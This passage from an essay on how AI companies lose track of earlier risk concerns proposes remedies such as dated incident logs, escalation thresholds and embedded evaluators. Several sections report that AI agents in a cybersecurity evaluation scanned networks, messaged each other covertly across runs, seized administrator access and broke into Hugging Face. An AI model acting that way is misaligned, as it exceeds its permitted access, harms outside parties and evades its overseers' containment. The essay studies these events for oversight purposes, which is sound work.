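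If people became less alarmed because they changed their judgement, their alarm should have fallen only for the dangers that the evidence made less likely. Recent evidence mostly gives more reason to worry about AI systems breaking rules to reach a goal. According to OpenAI's account, relayed in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models that broke into Hugging Face were extremely focused on solving a cybersecurity test. They exploited an unknown software flaw, worked their way to a machine with internet access and concluded that Hugging Face might have the solutions. Gaining access as a step towards another goal is close to what people meant by instrumental convergence in 2014.

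A survey should therefore ask separately about misread instructions and rule-breaking. If someone became less worried about both in 2023 and says this is because chatbots understand what we mean, they have given a good reason only for worrying less about misread instructions.

### A wider meaning of "safety"

Answers can also shift because the words in the question have changed meaning. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this has happened to "safety". They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it for the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. A concept can creep horizontally, to new kinds of harm, or vertically, to milder ones. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by more powerful children against less powerful ones. It expanded horizontally to include adults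 in offices and vertically to include acts that were neither repeated nor intentional.

Fearnley and Habli take their baseline from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They argue that AI safety has since expanded horizontally to include systemic injustice and threats to humanity's existence, and vertically to include users' emotional wellbeing.

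Measured alarm could fall without anyone changing their mind if people come to read "AI safety risks" more broadly. Suppose a researcher in 2021 takes the term to mean losing control of an AI system and rates her worry at 8. In 2026 she takes it to include biased hiring software and people becoming too attached to chatbots as well, and rates her worry about each of these at 4. She has forgotten nothing and still rates loss of control at 8, but her overall answer, the average of the three, is a little over 5.

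The effect could go the other way if the newer topics worry her more. How the meaning changed also depends on the community. For an engineer trained in safety science, existential risk is the recent addition, while someone who came to AI through Bostrom started with existential risk and finds biased hiring software new. An average over both groups could change for reasons unrelated to forgetting or alarm.

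I find it plausible that the word is now broader, but Fearnley and Habli don't establish when that happened or how far it went.

 

They compare today's discussion of AI with the definition used in another discipline, and support the comparison with selected quotations. They don't measure how AI researchers themselves used the word at two dates. The word's meaning can also narrow. They quote the British government's AI Safety Institute as including "systemic discrimination" among its concerns, but in 2025 it became the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to security risks.

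This explanation is easier to rule out than the others because a survey question can describe the event, such as an AI system copying itself to an outside server, without using the word "safety".

### Veterans who exaggerate and colleagues who leave

If veterans say that the field used to be more cautious and newcomers say it didn't, the newcomers may be right. People enjoy stories about higher standards in the old days, and a veteran disillusioned with her employer has a reason to remember its early years as better than they were. Even official accounts can make this mistake, as Anthropic's introduction to version 3.0 of its policy did. If the veterans are exaggerating, the survey result reflects a memory illusion rather than generational amnesia.

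An investigator could check veterans' memories against AI Impacts' old results by asking them what chance the median researcher at the two conferences gave in 2022 of an extremely bad outcome. The answer was 5%. Veterans who say 30% are probably remembering their own friends' views, and those who say "practically zero" are remembering too low a figure. But exaggeration can't explain everything, because some changes, such as the end of Anthropic's general pledge, are on record.

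Selective departure is also plausible, because many of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024. That year, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for protection for staff who speak out about serious risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). Some signatories still worked at these companies, so not everyone who was alarmed had left. We also can't tell from the letter whether leavers were more worried than stayers on average, since it leaves out people who quietly left for a better salary.

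On the formula above, selective departure can't lower the average by much at a company that has grown very fast. If stayers are 4% of the staff and were originally three points less worried than the group as a whole, the effect is 0.12 points. But this may underestimate how much departures matter, because the formula can be used to tell whose answers lowered the average but not why those people think as they do. If the people who left had stayed, they might have interviewed applicants, trained new staff or argued with them over lunch, and the new staff might have been more worried too. The formula counts this effect of departures as a difference between newcomers and the original group.

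Departures also affect the whole field less than they affect one company. When Jan Leike and John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic, they took their worries with them, and the average level of worry across all developers did not change.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

An open letter from 2026 suggests that a workforce of recent arrivals can still be alarmed. *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28 by employees of leading AI companies, warns that automated AI research might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One version lists 1,171 signers, and the total soon passed 1,200. They include Leike, who signed from Anthropic, and Schulman, who had moved to Thinking Machines, another AI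 company.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a count of signers that Andrew Trask made on the day of publication, using company sizes from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The letter does not give the signers' tenure, but we can estimate the minimum share of Anthropic's signers who joined after 2022. If about 2% of all its staff were already there at the end of 2022, the same share as among its researchers, that would be roughly 110 people. Even if all of them signed, about 80% of Anthropic's signers would have joined later. The 2% is uncertain, but even with 250 early staff, more than half of the signers would have joined later. The same calculation doesn't show that any of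 OpenAI's signers joined later, because early staff there, at about 4% of the total, would number more than 400, enough to account for every signature.

So at least several hundred people who joined Anthropic after 2022 were worried enough to sign. That is good evidence that new staff aren't necessarily complacent, but weaker evidence about newcomers to the field, since many of these signers will have worked on AI elsewhere. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that she had been in AI for a decade and kept being surprised by its progress, however often she updated her predictions. If she is right, she remembers expecting less progress, which is the opposite of hindsight bias.

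The letter can't show whether alarm had risen or fallen, because nobody had circulated the same text in 2022. We can also infer little from it about the 90% or more at each company who didn't sign. They may have disagreed, never seen it, or not wanted their names on it. At Anthropic, which endorsed the letter and whose chief executive signed it, signing carried little risk and may even have been the comfortable choice.

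The letter appeared a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally". Some employees may have signed because of what they had just seen, regardless of what they knew about earlier expectations. But the letter doesn't mention the incident, and its organizers presumably began work before the news came out.

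Signing also meant different things to different people. The Decoder notes that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The signers asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown, and some coverage blurred this distinction. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. An investigator in 2030 who relied on that report would think the signers had demanded more than they did, and might then accuse them of forgetting it.

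How bold the letter looks depends on the comparison. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years. Soares thought it "decent by the standards of 2024" but still too soft. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 2026 letter makes a more specific request than the 2023 statement but does not mention extinction. A newcomer who had never seen the earlier statement wouldn't notice the omission.

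The letter also doesn't show what its signers know about earlier promises. It says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its general pledge five months earlier. One signer might know that history and have concluded that a promise by one company doesn't work, while another might think that no company had ever offered to pause alone. The letter's website lists the signers' names, many with their employers, so an investigator could look up when each of them joined and send the survey to them and to colleagues who didn't sign.

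## Choosing a remedy for each kind of forgetting

Papworth and colleagues suggest treating generational amnesia by having older members of a community give younger ones an accurate account of the past. This can't work for personal amnesia, because the people giving the account have forgotten too, so they need a record that doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

If a group became calmer because its most alarmed members left, neither remedy will bring back their view. The people who stayed may remember their own opinions but never have known why their colleagues were so worried. If a group changed its mind for good reasons, it only needs to state them, so that newcomers can tell a considered change from forgetting.

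| Diagnosis | What may help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | Accounts from veterans, checked against documents | An archive that newcomers don't know about |
| Personal amnesia | The person's own dated statements | Conversations with other veterans |
| Memory illusion | Dated documents | Mentoring, which spreads the illusion |
| Departure of alarmed staff | What they wrote before leaving | Reminding those who stayed of their own views |
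| Changed judgement | A published explanation | Training meant to restore the old view |

Many groups will have several of these problems, and the order in which they address them matters. Veterans should check their memories against documents before they teach anyone.

### Mentoring and recorded interviews

A mentor can tell newcomers things they wouldn't think to look up, such as Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

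GAO's *NASA* (2002), an audit for the US Congress, describes a survey of all the space agency's programme and project managers. The managers learned lessons from earlier work mainly through reviews, briefings and informal discussions with colleagues, and the improvement they most wanted was mentoring. The survey does not show whether mentoring prevented any mistakes.

Some evidence also suggests that people can learn about the past without having been there. Anthropocene's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome?* (2020) notes that, in the British bird survey by Jones and colleagues, understanding of population trends was linked more closely to the ability to recognise species than to age. Participants said they had learned about birds from personal experience or from books. But keen birdwatchers are probably better at both recognising species and understanding trends, and the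 survey did not test mentoring.

Mentoring is hard to scale at a fast-growing company. If one OpenAI researcher in 34 was there four years ago, each veteran would have to mentor 33 colleagues. Recorded interviews would reach more people. The interviewer should first ask a veteran what she remembers, then show her what she wrote at the time, and keep both versions. If she misremembers, listeners will hear the correction along with the mistake.

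### Exit interviews

An exit interview may be the last easy chance to record the views of someone who is leaving because she is worried. She should say what she expects AI systems to do in the next few years, how she expects the company to respond, and what would change her mind. Her answers should be dated and kept where her former colleagues can read them.

There seems to be no direct evidence that such interviews preserve a sense of danger. People may hold back to protect their shares or references, and someone who has just quarrelled with her manager may make the company sound worse than it is.

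It would be better to ask all staff the same questions once a year. A leaver's last answers would then often predate her decision to go, so they would be less likely to reflect a final quarrel. The company could also compare the earlier answers of people who left and people who stayed, which it needs to do anyway to tell whether staff views shifted because people with certain views left or because people changed their minds.

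### NASA's neglected database

Written lessons help only if people read them. Since 1994, NASA has had an online database, the Lessons Learned Information System, to help its managers avoid repeating mistakes. GAO found that 27% of the managers had not heard of it before the survey. In the previous two years, 23% had submitted a lesson and 43% had not.

Managers had understandable reasons for neglecting it. One official said that going through the entries took about two weeks, and 58% of managers said NASA's systems did not let them find the right lessons at the right time. Some also worried that admitting mistakes would damage their careers, and one said that people "are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up."

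Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found little improvement. The auditors surveyed the managers of 28 missions launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database, but only six of them described it as useful. One manager found nothing helpful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box." Twelve managers had contributed lessons.

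Only ten of the 28 knew that NASA's rules required them to contribute lessons. That figure may make them look more careless than they were, because 11 of the 28 worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which had its own process for all its projects.

NASA had also weakened its rules. In 2002 and 2005, it required managers to record lessons throughout a project, but from 2007 they only had to do so at the end. Projects often last for years and change managers, so whoever writes up the lessons may know nothing about the early decisions.

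JPL had the best record of contributing. From 2006 to 2010, NASA staff added 178 lessons, of which 78 came from a single batch about the space shuttle. JPL wrote 57 of the other 100.

It also seemed to do this cheaply. Between the 2008 and 2010 financial years, JPL received $70,000 and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five. But the comparison is unfair, because Glenn's money also paid for agency-wide work and JPL added funds of its own. JPL may have done better simply because it made recording lessons part of every project.

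The audit counted only the lessons written, so we can't tell whether they made JPL's missions any safer. The US Navy's reactor programme may be a better model for getting people to learn from a record, since it taught thousands of people about the Challenger accident instead of waiting for them to look it up. An AI developer could likewise give anyone planning a cybersecurity test a page about what went wrong in earlier tests. In 2002, a NASA team drafted a similar plan to deliver lessons to people as they made critical decisions, but the agency never finalised it.

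### The reports on the Hugging Face break-in

Public incident reports can inform people outside the company, including former employees. On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The same day, METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and drew on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity.

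These reports should make it much harder to misremember what the agents did. OpenAI includes a table listing the date and time of each event, beginning in April. Wijk and colleagues quote the agents' own reasoning and explain where the data were incomplete.

They are less useful for working out what was normal at OpenAI that summer. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with the company to answer seven questions about the period from June 26 to July 13. The questions did not cover whether the misbehavior was part of a broader pattern, how good OpenAI's safeguards were, or what staff had expected the agents to do.

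OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. But one commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* found the terms too restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash.

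OpenAI's own report has gaps too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt the company gave the agents and examples of the agents' messages that its staff had shown at a conference three weeks earlier. Anyone who saves only the official report will lose these details.

A series of reports would make a better baseline than one dramatic case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving and wants companies to track them systematically. Readers would need to know how closely each company monitored its agents, because better monitoring will turn up more incidents even if behavior stays the same.

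### Rewriting an entry that says "concerning behavior"

Suppose a developer's incident log contains this entry: "Late June 2026. Concerning behavior in a cybersecurity evaluation. Responders informed." A reader in 2029 couldn't tell what happened or whether it would concern her. Like readers of the Chinese flood records, she would need to know what the writer thought was normal.

The version below uses OpenAI's account of the weeks before the break-in. The forecast is invented because that account doesn't give one.

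| Part of the entry | Rewritten text |
|---|---|
| Date | June 27, 2026 |
| System | AI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of their ability to exploit software flaws, in a closed research environment |
| Action | They scanned the internal network. They also left each other messages in a shared store of software packages and used the store as a stepping stone to other systems. |
| Earlier cases | Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. |
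| What staff had predicted | Designers intended each run to stay in its own container. In April, four of six team members wrote that agents in separate runs would not communicate this year (invented). |
| What staff did | Responders investigated. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| Added July 5 | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took it offline. |
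| Added July 20 | OpenAI concluded that agents in later runs had probably broken into Hugging Face. |

The new entry doesn't include a judgment that the behavior is concerning. A reader who thinks network scans are trivial can still see that the agents did something most of the team hadn't expected, and that it wasn't the first time. If nobody made a forecast, the writer should note that, because later readers may otherwise assume that everybody expected the behavior, or that nobody did.

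The additions are dated to limit hindsight bias. On June 27, the on-call staff did not know about the administrator access or the attack on Hugging Face, so it would be unfair to judge their advice as if they had known. The entry should also give their reasons for letting the run continue, which OpenAI's account of that day leaves out.

An entry like this also has to reach the right people. OpenAI writes that responders identified the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it on July 5 and 6. The company resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. The knowledge failed to spread within nine days, which was too soon for anyone to have forgotten it.

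### Thresholds written before the event

People can also set a threshold for what they would find unacceptable, before they get used to it. A useful threshold specifies an event that staff can observe, who must act, the deadline and the reason for the rule. Staff can apply it even if they are too new to know the field's history or have forgotten their own earlier views.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says more mildly that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to an earlier response. But its staff noticed the message board in both May and June, so the problem was partly that they did not agree on how to respond.

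OpenAI is developing triggers that will specify which behaviors staff must escalate and how to respond at each level of severity. They will cover unauthorized coordination between agents and attempts to get around boundaries, both of which occurred in May. This is a sensible change, but OpenAI drew up the list after the May incident, so the list's match with those behaviors doesn't show that it would cover the next incident.

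Companies can also loosen a threshold when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A written threshold can't prevent this, but anyone who compares the versions can see the change.

### Policies with a log of changes

A log of changes makes that comparison easier. OpenAI's page about the break-in, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (2026), gives the date of its original statement, July 21, and marks the updates of July 29 and August 26. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that dated corrections preserve a record of what organizations knew and why their accounts changed, and that the real failure would be changing those accounts silently.

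But a log won't help people who don't think they need to check it. Karnofsky and Anthropic both misdescribed policies that were still online, although other people used the old texts to find the errors. To reach staff with personal amnesia, a company could send everyone the old and new wording side by side whenever it changes a commitment.

The company should also keep the full text of every version, because someone summarising a change for the company's website may be tempted to call a major retreat a clarification.

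### Evaluators who stay

Outside evaluators could preserve some of what a company loses as its staff turn over. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

Anthropic has so far gone further. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR staff had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need permission to publish.

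Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Permanent placements would be particularly useful for preserving memory. If Anthropic's research staff keeps growing and turning over at recent rates, an evaluator who stays two years will have been there longer than about 87% of that staff.

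OpenAI's arrangement looks less promising in this respect. In November, it signed agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, which will send a team of six for four months. At OpenAI's recent growth rate, about three-quarters of the research staff will have been there longer than the team when it leaves. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman promised in September.

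Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. The restriction matters because staff often don't write down what they expect, so conversations may be the only way to learn this.

Evaluators may be less independent than they appear. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

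Even a fully independent evaluator can get used to what she sees, and after two years inside a company she may be as prone to personal amnesia as any employee. She could write down what surprises her in her first month and reread it before each report. The first embedded evaluators have only just started, so it is too early to know whether they will help a company remember anything.

### When the old baseline was wrong

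Preserving old expectations could also do harm. If a company keeps reminding its staff of what people feared in 2014, the staff may focus on dangers that no longer look likely and miss new ones. An engineer who worries mainly about AI taking instructions too literally might not watch closely enough for agents that understand the rules and break them anyway.

NASA's database, for example, contained more than 900 lessons by 2002. GAO found that lessons stayed there indefinitely without anyone reviewing whether they were still relevant. In 2012, managers were still complaining that the database was out of date.

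Old baselines can also lead people to prepare too late. This would have happened to a company that relied on the 2022 forecasts about the Mathematical Olympiad.

These are good reasons not to treat old expectations as instructions, but they don't justify throwing them away. A company can keep the original text and add a dated note on whether anyone still holds the view, what evidence has come in since, and when someone will next review it. In the note on literal-minded AI, the company could write that language models usually understand what people mean, but that a system trained very differently might revive the concern. Newcomers could then read a short list of current concerns and consult the older ones as needed.

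The company must also decide who can declare a fear outdated. A team with a release deadline has an incentive to call a fear outdated, so someone outside the team should approve the note. That person should check whether the stated reason concerns the danger itself or only the lack of a disaster so far, which is what reassured NASA about the foam.
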